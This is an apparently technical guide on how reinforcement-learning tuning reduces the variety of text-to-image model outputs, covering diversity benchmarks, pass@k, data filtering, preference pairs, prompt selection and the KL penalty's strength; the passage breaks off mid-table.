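Drawing a vague prompt many times shows what a model does by default. To find out what it can still do on request, Chen and colleagues built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts that each ask for something specific. Each of its four parts has 800 prompts and its own metric:

- **Identity.** The prompts ask for portraits that combine 3 age groups, 6 ethnicities, 2 genders and 40 features such as arched eyebrows. A face-recognition network measures the average similarity between all the faces, so a lower score means more variety.
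- **Style.** The prompts pair a subject with one of 27 art styles. For each generated image, the metric finds the most similar painting in a large collection. It estimates what share of the collection the model would eventually reach and divides this by the share that real paintings reach.
- **Layout.** The prompts ask for two to five objects of one kind. A detector draws boxes around the objects, and the metric is 1 minus the average overlap between the boxes in different images of the same prompt.
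- **Tone.** The prompts use 18 keywords for saturation, contrast and brightness. The metric adds up the standard deviations of these three properties over all the images.

Chen and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPS-v2.1 with three existing methods: Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO and SRPO. The first two compare images within a group, while SRPO adjusts the model by following the reward's gradient.

| Metric | Untuned FLUX.1-dev | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | SRPO |
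|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face similarity (lower is better) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 | 0.259 |
| Style | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.234 |
| Layout | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 | 0.580 |
| Tone | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 | 0.352 |

Flow-GRPO lost three quarters of its style coverage and more than half of its tonal spread. The prompts already contained words such as "Rococo" and "dimly lit", so these are losses of range. Adding a CLIP score for prompt-following to the reward reduced the damage. Style coverage was 0.133 and face similarity was 0.276, about the same as in the untuned model.

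SRPO's images were more varied than the untuned model's on everything except tone. But SRPO ran for only 20 steps, compared with 300 for the other two, and its HPS-v2.1 score ended slightly below the untuned model's. It may have kept its variety partly because it optimized the reward so little. Chen and colleagues also had an interest in the result, because they built the benchmark alongside their own method, D²-Align, which scores best on all four metrics.

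None of the four metrics measures whether an image matches its prompt. A model that drew Cubist pictures for Rococo prompts and vice versa could still get a good style score. Random changes in brightness would raise the tone score. Miscounting objects would even raise the layout score, because an image with two boats overlaps less with an image of three. Anyone using the benchmark should therefore add a test of prompt-following.

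Unlike the other metrics, the layout metric compares images generated from the same prompt, so it measures within-prompt diversity. The face metric has some outside support. In *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), similarity scores from a face network distinguished the images that 25 people judged more varied from those they judged less varied, although each of those images showed several faces.

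A model can lose variety in its default outputs but keep the range it can produce on request, or the reverse. A team therefore needs both specific prompts like DivGenBench's to test range and vague prompts to test default variety, generating many images from each vague prompt.

### Measuring reliability

The basic measure of reliability is pass@1, the share of single images that are acceptable, averaged over prompts. For users who look at several images, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k is acceptable. If a team has generated n images for a prompt and m of them are acceptable, an unbiased estimate is

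pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With two acceptable images out of eight, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%.

The definition of "acceptable" can change the result substantially. GenEval's official rule accepts an image that shows at least the requested number of each object, while Zhang and Liu required the exact number. Under the official rule, 64% of the same images from the original SD3.5-M were acceptable, as were 94% of those from the tuned version, a gain of 30 points instead of the 40 found under the strict rule. The gain was smaller because the original model drew extra objects more often, which only the strict rule penalized. A team should write down its rule before looking at any images.

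Averages can also hide prompts that got worse. Zhang and Liu compared two tuned checkpoints whose average success rates differed by less than one point. On 117 of the 553 prompts, however, their success rates differed by more than 10 points, with each checkpoint ahead on some. Listing the prompts whose success rates fell takes little extra work and reveals these losses.

The artifact rate needs a separate count because object detectors aren't designed to detect defects such as melted hands or garbled textures. Reviewers who don't know which checkpoint made each image check it against a written list of defects, and the artifact rate is the share of images with at least one. Artifacts are often rare enough to need large samples. If reviewers find none in 300 independent images, the true rate could still be about 1%. Reliably telling a 5% rate from an 8% rate takes about 1,000 images from each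 checkpoint, and more if several come from the same prompt.

### Why one-image votes miss repetition

Blind human comparison covers the aspects of quality that no rule describes. Reviewers see one image from each checkpoint for the same prompt, in random order, and pick the better one or call a tie.

Such votes measure the quality of single images. Suppose one checkpoint draws the same attractive orange skull from every seed, and reviewers prefer it to another checkpoint's varied skulls 60% of the time. The first checkpoint would also win 60% of the votes if it drew a thousand different skulls, all equally attractive. Reviewers never see two of its skulls together, so adding more reviewers wouldn't reveal the repetition.

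Chen and colleagues ran two separate studies, each with 20 people. In one, participants picked the best single image for each of 100 prompts. In the other, they looked at 80 sets of images and chose the model that best showed the requested variety. When the requested variety was in tone, they chose the untuned FLUX.1-dev 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%.

*T-DIG* (2026) has a good format for such a study. Reviewers see the prompt, a named kind of variation and two sets of four images. They score each set from 1 to 10 on how much it varies in that way and how well it matches the prompt. The researchers report how often one method's images are more varied, and how often they are more varied while matching the prompt at least as well. The second figure excludes cases where a method gains variety by following the prompt less closely.

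### The scorecard

For a studio, the most useful single figure may be the number of different usable images in a batch. Suppose one checkpoint produces seven acceptable images out of eight, with a similarity of 0.9 between each pair, and another produces four out of eight, with a similarity of 0.5. The Vendi score of the acceptable images is 1.6 for the first checkpoint and 2.9 for the second. The sets should not be cut to the same size here, because the figure should reflect the loss from having fewer acceptable images. A customer who takes the first image generated would prefer the first checkpoint, which succeeds 88% of the time, compared with 50% for the second.

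The scorecard below has one row for each measure. The last two columns give suggested starting points, one for a service that delivers a single image and one for a tool that helps a studio explore.

| Measure | How to fill it in | One-image service | Studio tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | Acceptable images, averaged over prompts | Main target | Set a minimum |
| pass@8 | Formula above, from at least eight seeds | Record it | Keep it high |
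| Artifact rate | Blind count of visible defects | Main target | Low enough to sort through |
| Prompts that got worse | Those that lost more than 10 points | Close to none | A few are tolerable |
| One-image preference | Blind votes | Should win | Need not win |
| Variety of acceptable images | Mean DINOv2 distance, equal numbers | Record it | Should not fall |
| Different usable images per batch | Vendi score of the acceptable images out of eight | Ignore it | Main target |
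| Range | Specific prompts, checked for prompt-following | Should not fall | Should not fall |

Range matters in both columns because the card buyer also needs the model to follow a request for a woodcut or a dim room. It matters even more for a model that other people will adapt, since they will ask for styles its developers never thought to test.

A service that draws people needs one more row, for how often different groups appear when the prompt doesn't specify anyone's appearance. The count has to be per prompt as well as overall, because a model that always draws nurses as women and engineers as men can look balanced across the whole test while offering no gender variety for either prompt.

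## Choosing the images, preference pairs and prompts

Once a team has baseline scores, it can choose its training data. Most of the advice on this comes from developers, especially Krea, describing their own work, and they publish few measurements of the effects of individual data choices. A team that copies one of these choices should then rerun its own scorecard.

### Starting from a model that can still change

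Krea wanted FLUX.1 Krea to avoid the glossy look of other generators, and it thought most open models had already gone through too much post-training to lose that look. LoraAI's *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details*, which retells Krea's explanation, calls such models "baked". Krea started instead from flux-dev-raw, an untuned model supplied by Black Forest Labs. The raw model's pictures were much worse than those of the best finished models, but it could reproduce many objects, people, camera angles and media and compose coherent scenes. Its output ranged from crude to beautiful.

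Earlier tuning is hard to undo with reinforcement learning because it learns only from images the current model draws. If a model draws a grainy film photograph once in 100 images, about 21% of groups of 24 images will contain one. If earlier tuning has cut that to once in 10,000, only 0.24% of groups will, so there is almost never a grainy image to reward. Supervised fine-tuning can bring back a lost style because it trains on images the team supplies, but the team needs enough examples to teach the style again.

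Even flux-dev-raw had gone through guidance distillation, which trains a network to produce in one prediction the result that normally takes two with guidance. Guidance reduces variety, so this step may already have made the model's images somewhat less varied. Krea also had to write a custom loss to fine-tune the model.

There is little evidence on how much the starting model matters. fal, a company that hosts image models, used paintings by Thomas Cole to train one adapter for FLUX.1 Krea and another for the standard FLUX.1 [dev]. Both adapters learned the style, and fal thought the images from the Krea version were more diverse, but it judged this by eye in a post promoting FLUX.1 Krea. FLUX.1 Krea has also been tuned, so if the difference is real, how a model was tuned may matter as much as whether it was tuned.

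With a raw model, the team also has to do all the polishing. For a greeting-card service with a few thousand good images, a small adapter on a finished model is probably the better choice. The team can quickly check each candidate model by generating images in the target style with 32 seeds per prompt. If a few are usable, tuning can make such images common, but if none are, the team will have to teach the style from scratch.

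### Filters and the styles they remove

Few teams pretrain a generator, but any team that picks a tuning set from a larger pool of images has to filter that pool, and most filters favour some styles over others.

The usual method scores each image for beauty or technical quality and keeps the high scorers. Lee and colleagues object that such a filter can throw out a deliberately blurred photograph. The talk published by AI Engineer gives the example of a low-resolution image with the look of an old cathode-ray (CRT) screen, which is a poor photograph by ordinary standards but a good example of a style some users want.

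Krea criticized LAION's aesthetic predictor for favouring women and blurry backgrounds, but it markets its own model on stylistic range, so independent evidence is useful. *The Algorithmic Gaze* (2026) audited the predictor. When used to build a dataset of about 1.2 billion images, the predictor disproportionately kept images whose captions mentioned women and removed those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people. On about 330,000 artworks, it gave the highest scores to realistic landscapes, cityscapes and portraits by Western and Japanese artists. A team that selects images with this predictor will tend to unintentionally exclude abstract art and much of the world's painting.

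The damage depends heavily on the cutoff. Suppose clean photographs score 6 on average and CRT images 4.5, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Lowest score kept | Photographs kept | CRT images kept |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.9% | 93% |
| 5 | 84% | 31% |
| 6 | 50% | 7% |

A cutoff of 3 hardly changes the mix, while a cutoff of 6 makes CRT images 7.5 times rarer relative to photographs. Lee and colleagues use quality and aesthetic filters at higher training resolutions, but only to drop extremely poor images. They don't sample high-scoring images more often.

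Microsoft's Lens team filtered more heavily, removing images that scored below 3 on a different aesthetic predictor, along with blurry, under-exposed and over-exposed ones (*Lens*, 2026). The finished model scores 0.930 on GenEval, against 0.840 for the larger Z-Image, so these filters don't prevent a model from following prompts about objects. But GenEval doesn't test for blur or darkness, and a model trained on few dark photographs may struggle with a prompt for a dimly lit room.

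Lee and colleagues also keep ugly images if the captions describe them accurately. Users can then name a fault, such as oversaturation, in a negative prompt. The negative prompt replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula, so the sampler moves away from what it describes. This works only if the model has learned what the fault looks like.

An attractive image with an incomplete caption can do more harm. Lee's example is a photograph of a painting on a white wall, with a caption that describes only the painting. The model learns that paintings come with white walls, so a user who asks for a painting gets the wall too. Krea couldn't get its captioning model to mention the wall reliably, so it removed such images or sampled them less often.

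### AI-generated images and rare styles

Krea tries to keep all AI-generated images out of pretraining. Lee and colleagues found that even a small share of them biases the model's output. They think this is because synthetic images are easier to learn than real ones, which also limits how good the model can become. In the talk, Lee described synthetic aesthetics as "sticky". A developer who trains on another model's pictures quickly gets a generator that makes attractive images, but they look like the other model's.

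Krea detects these images with its own classifiers. It uses a large vision-language model to label whether images look AI-generated, then trains a small network on those labels so that it can classify billions of images with less compute. Lee called the results somewhat reliable. The Lens team included public synthetic images in its pretraining data, but nobody has trained the same model with and without them and compared the variety of the outputs.

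Common images can still crowd out rare ones after a team removes the bad images. During midtraining, Lee and colleagues group similar images into clusters, then group the clusters, and sample across the hierarchy. Suppose a pool of a million images has ten clusters of 99,000 common photographs and ten clusters of 1,000 images in rare styles. A random sample would be about 1% rare styles. If the team takes at most 5,000 images from each cluster, it gets 50,000 common photographs and all 10,000 rare images, which make up 17% of the set.

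Clustering can still lose individual subjects. A particular footballer, for example, may share a cluster with thousands of others and drop out of the sample. Lee and colleagues therefore took the top 90% of English Wikipedia articles by a measure of importance, removed subjects that nobody could draw, and searched their captions for the remaining 5 million or so. They gave priority to images of rare subjects and checked afterwards that none had disappeared. Lee said he didn't know how much this helped. The method also protects only subjects that have names, so whether a style that no caption mentions stays in the sample depends entirely on the clustering.

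A small team can do a simpler version of this. It can cluster a tuning set of 20,000 images in an afternoon, look at a few images from each cluster, and limit how many it keeps from the largest clusters.

### Small sets for supervised fine-tuning

Krea has people choose the images for supervised fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues assemble a small set for each visual domain, such as illustration or photography, and later merge the resulting checkpoints. They find that quality matters far more than size once a set is big enough. Fewer than a million samples were enough to post-train FLUX.1 Krea, although more data still improved stability and reduced bias, according to *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model*.

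Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce its training set, so the mix of images in that set becomes the model's default. If nine out of ten portraits in the set show a young woman in evening light, an unspecific request for a portrait will usually produce the same kind of image. A curator who picks the best images one at a time can easily build such a set by accident. It is better to set quotas for subject, style, lighting and framing first, then pick the best images to fill each quota.

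Captions give the team some control over whether a look becomes a default or an option. As with the white wall, if the set is full of grainy photographs and no caption mentions grain, we should expect the model to learn to add grain to everything. If the captions say "film grain", the model can learn to connect the look with the words. A team should therefore describe the look in the captions if it wants range, and can leave it out if it wants a house style.

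Krea also added high-quality synthetic images from Krea 1, its own earlier model, to the fine-tuning set for FLUX.1 Krea, and LoraAI reports that they helped stabilize the performance of checkpoints. Lee's remark that synthetic images are easy to learn may explain why. A set with fewer odd textures and unusual compositions gives the model less to get wrong, but it also exposes the model to less of the variety found in real images.

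This drawback mattered little for FLUX.1 Krea. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* presents the model as the open version of Krea 1, so it was meant to copy Krea 1's look. A team that trains on images from another team's generator gets a look it didn't choose. Before committing to the synthetic images, it can run two short fine-tunes, one with them and one without, and compare artifact rates and the range of outputs. If the synthetic images mainly fix hands and lettering, the team could use them only for prompts about those.

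### Where preference pairs come from

Krea 2's preference optimization has two stages. Lee and colleagues first train on many synthetic pairs, which an automatic pipeline produces without human votes. They compare this to delta learning, a method from language models in which the model learns from the difference between two examples, even if neither is very good. Most pairs include at least one image from the model they are training. The second stage uses only human choices, which Krea collects in house from people who know the model's strengths and quirks.

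Building preference pairs from the model's own images focuses training on mistakes the model makes. A pair from two older generators might teach it to avoid a fault it never had. If both images are unlike anything the model generates, training can also push it in unhelpful directions, which is one cause of the drift that preference optimization is prone to.

The source of the other image matters too. Suppose a team wants to fix malformed hands, so it pairs each of its model's bad hands with a good hand from a stronger commercial generator. If that generator's pictures are glossier, the glossy image wins every pair, and the model learns to make glossier images as well as better hands. The team can mostly avoid this problem by using two images from its own model, one with a good hand and one with a bad hand. Where that isn't possible, it can at least match the images by style, for example by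 pairing woodcuts with woodcuts, so that the pairs don't teach the model to prefer woodcuts to photographs or the reverse.

In-house annotators may also notice repetition, which one-image votes normally don't capture. Someone who has already seen a hundred of the model's orange skulls may pick a woodcut skull because it is a change. This is only a guess, and familiarity could equally make annotators stop noticing a house style they helped create.

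For FLUX.1 Krea, the company also made sure annotators saw varied sets of images, and it often ran several rounds of preference optimization. Varied sets make the votes more useful, since a choice between two nearly identical pictures is mostly noise.

### Whose taste to train on

Krea argued for a single taste in its July 2025 post on FLUX.1 Krea, which *the rise of opinionated models* quotes at length. Krea thinks large and diverse preference data helps with text rendering, anatomy and prompt-following, where there is a right answer. For aesthetics, it calls mixing tastes "almost adversarial". Its example is one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings. A model could easily learn either taste, but training it on both users' votes satisfies neither user.

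Tuning to a single taste deliberately narrows the model, so users who don't share that taste have to work against the default with every prompt. According to LoraAI, Krea found that overfitting to certain styles often works better and is easier to manage, which is reasonable for a company whose customers want a particular look.

The earlier example of two groups of annotators shows when each side is right. One group gives a stark photograph 3 points, a lush painting 0 and a picture in between 2. The other group swaps the scores for the photograph and the painting. If a point is worth the same to both groups, average satisfaction is as follows.

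| What the model draws | Both groups, one image | Both groups, best of eight | Photograph group only, one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the in-between picture | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the photograph | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Photograph and painting equally often | 1.5 | almost 3 | 1.5 |

The bland compromise is best for a service that gives one image to a mixed public. If the customers already share a taste, a model trained on that taste alone is better. For people who look through a batch, the best model draws both extremes, but training on pooled votes or a single taste won't produce such a model unless something else keeps the images varied.

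There is little evidence from actual use. The essay that quotes Krea's post compares FLUX.1 Krea with OpenAI's generator on descriptions of three photographs. Its author thought OpenAI's picture of a cat was more correct but much preferred Krea's. That is one person's taste, and the comparison can't show how varied either model's images are because it uses only one image per prompt from each.

Teams can avoid part of the dispute by asking annotators separately which image has fewer faults and which they like more. They can then pool everyone's answers about faults but keep the answers about taste separate by annotator or style. They can also ask the fashion photographer to judge fashion photographs and the minimalist to judge line drawings, so that their tastes never conflict on the same prompt. When a prompt names no style, teams still have to choose a default style or deliberately keep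 several.

### Prompts for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs prompts but no images, because the model generates its own during training. Lee and colleagues start with a broad pool of styles, subjects and settings and track how each prompt's images score as training proceeds. They then remove or give less weight to prompts that are too easy or too hard, or whose images all score nearly the same.

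Easy prompts waste computation. If each image is scored only as right or wrong and the model succeeds 98% of the time, all 24 images in a group will be right in 62% of groups, and those groups produce no update. When 23 images are right and one is wrong, dividing by the small standard deviation gives the failure an advantage of −4.8 and each success only +0.2. If the detector misjudged that one image, the update strongly penalizes a correct image.

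Learned scorers have a similar problem. Four skulls that score 22.01, 22.00, 22.00 and 21.99 get advantages as large as if the gaps were a whole point. A difference of a hundredth of a point is probably noise or a slight bias towards gloss. Dropping prompts whose images score almost the same may help to protect variety, because four very different skulls can be equally good, and there is then no reason to train the model to favour one of them.

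Removing prompts that the model always fails does limited harm, because skills can carry over from other prompts, as position did in SD3.5-M. The removed prompts may also become useful later, so a team should retest them from time to time.

Flow-GRPO set its prompt mix in advance, according to how well the original model did on each skill. The ratio was 7:5:3:1:1:0 for position, counting, colours on two objects, single colours, two objects and single objects, so position prompts made up 41% of the total. Single objects left little to improve, since the original model already drew 98% of them correctly under GenEval's official rule, which is looser than Zhang and Liu's. Training raised accuracy on two-object prompts from 78% to 99% under the official rule, although they were only 6% of the mix. Every position prompt also asks for two objects, which probably helped.

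The Lens team argues instead for a broad set of prompts that matches the range of the pretraining data. It listed 8,406 items under headings such as people, food, fictional worlds and text, and had GPT-4.1 write one prompt for each. It then trained the same base model for 180 steps on the full set and on reduced sets, using DiffusionNFT, an alternative to GRPO. CVTG and OneIG's text score measure how well a model renders words.

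| Prompts used | GenEval | CVTG average | OneIG text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter (about 2,100) | 0.916 | | |
| Half (about 4,200) | 0.920 | | |
| All except text prompts | | 0.832 | 0.946 |
| All 8,406 | 0.930 | 0.869 | 0.960 |

The number of prompts made little difference. Using all the prompts instead of a quarter of them added 1.4 points on GenEval, a gap small enough that a second training run might change it. Each step used 48 prompts, so the full run drew 8,640, or about one pass through the set. The quarter-size run went through its prompts about four times and still got most of the benefit. A team that can't write 8,000 prompts can reasonably start with 2,000 varied ones.

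Leaving out a whole category of prompts made a larger difference. The model trained without text prompts scored 3.7 points lower on CVTG than the one trained with them. Prompts about dogs and ties probably help a lot with drawing two objects together but little with rendering words. The comparison doesn't include scores for the base model, so it is unclear whether the model trained without text prompts got worse at text or just improved less.

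The comparison also doesn't show how a smaller pool affects variety, because the Lens team reports only OneIG's text score for these runs and not its diversity score. Art style is not among the team's main headings or the details it adds to prompts, such as colour, count and spatial relations. Every image must also pass a check that it is "structurally coherent and physically plausible", which a Cubist portrait might fail. A team that wants its model to keep producing varied images should add prompts for woodcuts, Cubism and dim rooms, and make sure that the reward gives credit for them.

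Images can become less varied even for kinds of prompts that were left out of training. Flow-GRPO's training included no single-object prompts, yet the images for those prompts became more alike. A team's diversity test should therefore include any prompts the team leaves out of training.

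## Setting the strength of the KL penalty

The KL penalty limits how far training for reward moves the model from the reference model, which careful prompt selection doesn't do. A team sets the penalty's strength, β, before training starts. The runs discussed here use values between 0 and 0.04, but the same value can restrict the model tightly in one setup and loosely in another.

### The target that β defines

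For one prompt, let p(x) be the tuned model's probability of drawing image x. Penalized training maximizes

J(p) = Σ p(x) r(x) − β Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / p_ref(x))

Now define p\*(x) = p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, the distribution given earlier as the optimum. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β ln(p\*(x) / p_ref(x)) + β ln Z. When we substitute this into J, p_ref cancels:

J(p) = β ln Z − β Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / p\*(x)) = β ln Z − β KL(p ‖ p\*)

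The term β ln Z doesn't depend on the tuned model. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is largest when p equals p\*. Penalized training is therefore an attempt to match the target distribution p\*, which β determines.

Suppose a base model draws three kinds of portrait. Studio photographs make up 60% of its images and score 0.80, paintings make up 30% and score 0.82, and grainy film photographs make up 10% and score 0.90. The table gives the target for several values of β. The effective number of kinds is the Vendi score the images would have if the three kinds had nothing in common.

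| β | Studio | Painting | Film | Effective number of kinds | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.5 | 0.816 |
| 1 | 59% | 30% | 11% | 2.5 | 0.817 |
| 0.1 | 48% | 30% | 22% | 2.8 | 0.828 |
| 0.05 | 34% | 25% | 41% | 2.9 | 0.846 |
| 0.02 | 4% | 5% | 91% | 1.4 | 0.892 |
| 0.01 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 1.0 | 0.900 |

At β = 0.1 the target is more even than the base model, and at β = 0.02 it is almost all film photographs. Film overtakes studio portraits when β falls below about 0.056. This threshold is the gap between their scores divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their base shares, or 0.1 / ln 6. Just below it, a small change in β changes the mix a lot.

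### Is the objective designed to collapse?

The example partly supports the title of a 2025 paper by GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, *KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse*. With β = 0.02, the target is 91% one kind of image, so training longer or more accurately only brings the model closer to a collapsed distribution. The objective also has no term that favours an even mix. Images with equal scores keep their original proportions, so film photographs would stay rare even if all three kinds of portrait scored 0.90.

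The mix was more even at β = 0.1 only because the rarest kind happened to score highest. If studio portraits had scored 0.90 and film 0.80, the same β would have given 78%, 17% and 5%, which is less even than the base model's mix.

Whether a run collapses depends on how large the differences in reward are compared with β, not on the objective alone. A reward gap of 0.1 between two images multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward image by 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by 148 at β = 0.02. "Designed to collapse" fairly describes runs where the penalty is small relative to the reward gaps, but not every penalized run.

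The KL penalty protects rare kinds of image least. If a model stops producing a kind that made up a share s of its images and keeps the others in proportion, the KL divergence is −ln(1 − s). With a penalty weight of β, the penalty is 0.69β for a kind that made up half of the images, 0.11β for a tenth, and 0.01β for one in 100. A rare style can therefore disappear while the measured divergence stays small, so a team should still test the range of images directly.

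### What β multiplies in the training code

Training can't easily compute the divergence between two distributions of finished images, so it adds up a penalty over the denoising steps. At each step, the tuned and reference models draw from bell curves of the same width but with different centres, and the KL divergence between two such curves is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the variance. For the Flow-GRPO sampler, Liu and colleagues derive

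KL at one step = (Δt / 2) × (σₜ(1 − t) / (2t) + 1/σₜ)² × ‖v − v_ref‖²

Here Δt is the length of the step, v and v_ref are the velocities that the two models predict, and σₜ = a√(t / (1 − t)) is the added noise. The noise level a is 0.7 in their runs.

At t = 0.5, σₜ equals a. With a = 0.7, the squared bracket is (0.35 + 1.43)², or 3.16. With a = 0.35, it is (0.175 + 2.86)², or 9.19. Halving the noise makes the penalty for the same change in velocity 2.9 times as large, although β hasn't changed. A team that copied β = 0.04 but used the lower noise level would apply a much stronger penalty. To keep the penalty at its original strength, it would need to set β to about 0.014.

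Substituting the formula for σₜ shows that this ratio is the same at every step:

KL at one step = (Δt / 2) × ((1 − t) / t) × (a/2 + 1/a)² × ‖v − v_ref‖²

The penalty also varies greatly over the course of generation. The factor (1 − t)/t is 0.11 at t = 0.9, near the start, and 9 at t = 0.1, near the end, so the same change in velocity is penalized 81 times as heavily at the later point. But the first steps settle most of an image's composition, so the penalty is weakest where a change can do most to make different seeds produce similar images. *DiverseGRPO* strengthens the penalty at early steps. The factor of 81 isn't an exact measure of the imbalance, because the same change in velocity doesn't affect the picture equally at every step.

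The scale of the reward also matters. Standard GRPO divides scores by the standard deviation of the group, so a penalty of β on the rescaled scores corresponds to β times that standard deviation in the original points. The penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the original scores, when the reward model gives the images in a group nearly equal scores. In the earlier example, skulls scoring 23, 22, 22 and 21 had a standard deviation of 0.71. If they had scored 22.01, 22.00, 22.00 and 21.99, the standard deviation would be 0.0071 and the penalty 100 times weaker.

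*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) removed this division from unpenalized runs on SD3.5-M. The images became slightly more varied, with their average DINOv3 distance, multiplied by 100, rising from 18.2 to 19.4 after training on text rendering and from 15.6 to 15.9 after training on GenEval. Accuracy on the trained task fell by only one point in each case. Both distances remained below the untuned model's 21.8, so the change is not a substitute for a penalty.

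Some samplers need a different formula, and codebases don't always use the full one. Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give an exact penalty for CPS, a sampler that adds less noise than Flow-GRPO's, in *Flow-DPPO*. They point out that earlier CPS code left out the division by twice the variance for numerical stability. If the noise at a step has a standard deviation of 0.1, leaving out the division makes the penalty 50 times smaller. Two teams could therefore both report β = 0.01 with CPS but have applied penalties of very different strengths.

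The measured divergence from the pretrained model is therefore more informative than β, as long as the runs use the same sampler. How far a model moves for a given gain depends on the whole training method, not only on the penalty. Ping and colleagues tuned SD3.5-M on several rewards at once, once with Flow-GRPO and once with their own method, which blocks certain updates after the model has moved too far from its previous version. Their method produced a lower divergence than Flow-GRPO (0.0025 against 0.0038) and higher scores on GenEval2, a newer version of the object benchmark (48.1 against 39.9), and on HPSv2 for prompts outside the training set (0.360 against 0.349).

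### Training with and without the penalty

Liu and colleagues trained SD3.5-M on three rewards, each with and without a KL penalty. They set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.04 for GenEval and text rendering and to 0.01 for PickScore, and kept the other GRPO settings the same. They generated images for DrawBench, a set of varied prompts, and scored them with DeQA, which measures distortion and texture damage, and ImageReward, a preference scorer. The untuned model scored 4.07 on DeQA and 0.87 on ImageReward.

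| Training reward | Penalty | Score on trained task | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | none | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | β = 0.04 | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text rendering | none | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text rendering | β = 0.04 | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | none | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | β = 0.01 | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

For the two rule-based rewards, the penalty preserved image quality with almost no loss of performance on the trained task. An object detector doesn't measure texture or lighting, so both can deteriorate without the penalty. PickScore does respond to quality, so there the penalty mainly prevented the collapse into a single style described earlier. Liu and colleagues judged that collapse by looking at the images and did not report a diversity score.

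They also conclude that a penalty is not equivalent to stopping early. If the penalty only slowed training, a penalized run would pass through the same models as an unpenalized one, but later, and a team could get the same result by stopping the unpenalized run sooner. In their runs, a suitable penalty let the model reach the same high reward with better images, although training took longer. The GenEval rows are good evidence of this, because the two models have the same score but very different quality. Part of the gap might still come from training the unpenalized model for some time after it first reached 0.95. A stricter test would compare the two runs each time they reach the same reward.

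Zhang and Liu examined the released GenEval checkpoint trained without a penalty. It gives every image the pale background mentioned earlier and produces nearly identical compositions from different seeds. Its average accuracy is close to the penalized version's, with 92% of images correct by their strict rule, compared with 91%. But its success rate is more than ten points below the original model's on ten prompts, compared with only one prompt for the penalized checkpoint. The table gives the number of correct images out of 32 for some of the prompts where the checkpoints differ most.

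| Prompt | Original | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| a purple bear | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| a brown orange | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| a white sandwich | 9 | 27 | 1 |
| a cow and a horse | 9 | 30 | 3 |
| a red umbrella and a blue couch | 24 | 31 | 9 |

The penalized model improved on nine of the ten prompts that got worse without the penalty, so training could fix failures such as the white sandwich. The two successes at the top of the table show that the penalty also has a drawback, since it kept the model drawing the purple bear as a toy. The brown orange is a less convincing gain, because the unpenalized model passes the detector's check by drawing a dried slice.

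### How much variety the penalty saves

The penalized GenEval checkpoint still lost a third of its within-prompt diversity. Results on learned rewards are similar. Liu, Li and colleagues tuned SD3.5-M and the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 with two preference scorers, using GRPO with and without a KL penalty. They compared diversity at matched reward levels, so the penalized runs don't look more diverse just because they learned less. The table gives the average DreamSim distance and the share of the loss in distance that the penalty prevented.

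| Model and reward | Untuned | GRPO | GRPO with KL | Share of loss saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, PickScore | 0.748 | 0.380 | 0.415 | 10% |
| SD 1.5, HPSv2 | 0.748 | 0.425 | 0.434 | 3% |
| SD3.5-M, PickScore | 0.647 | 0.376 | 0.401 | 9% |
| SD3.5-M, HPSv2 | 0.647 | 0.387 | 0.403 | 6% |

The Vendi score was higher with the penalty than without it in all four cases. For SD3.5-M tuned on PickScore, it was 72.7 before tuning, 36.2 after plain GRPO and 39.1 with the penalty. Recall, measured against the untuned model's images, also rose each time, but only from 0.07 to 0.08 in that case. A CLIP-based distance rose in two cases and fell very slightly in the other two.

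They also compared reward at matched diversity. The penalty raised the reward in three cases, for instance from 0.541 to 0.596 for SD 1.5 on HPSv2, on a scale from 0 to 1. It lowered the reward from 0.593 to 0.550 for SD 1.5 on PickScore. So the penalty usually gave a better trade-off between reward and diversity.

In these runs, the penalty preserved much less diversity than the pictures in the Flow-GRPO paper suggest. Each row has only one penalized run, and a different β might have done better. Liu, Li and colleagues also used penalized GRPO as a baseline for their own method, so they had less reason to tune it. Still, the results are consistent with the loss of variety in the penalized GenEval checkpoint.

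He and colleagues got a more favourable result. With β = 0.01, the diversity of SD3.5-M's images was 21.7 after 2,000 steps on GenEval, almost the same as the untuned model's 21.8. But the model reached only 0.81 on GenEval, compared with 0.94 without the penalty, so it may have kept its diversity partly by learning less. They also measured diversity on DrawBench prompts, whereas Zhang and Liu used prompts like those in training, where we would expect images to change most.

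It seems safest to assume that a well-chosen β can keep images from becoming distorted or converging on one style, but won't by itself restore within-prompt diversity to the base model's level when the reward is high.

### The case against a uniform penalty

The most common complaint about the KL penalty is that it slows learning. He et al. trained SD3.5-M to draw one to nine objects, then tested it on ten or eleven, which were not included in that training. They ran each setting for 2,000 steps.

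| Run | 1 to 9 objects | 10 objects | 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| β = 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
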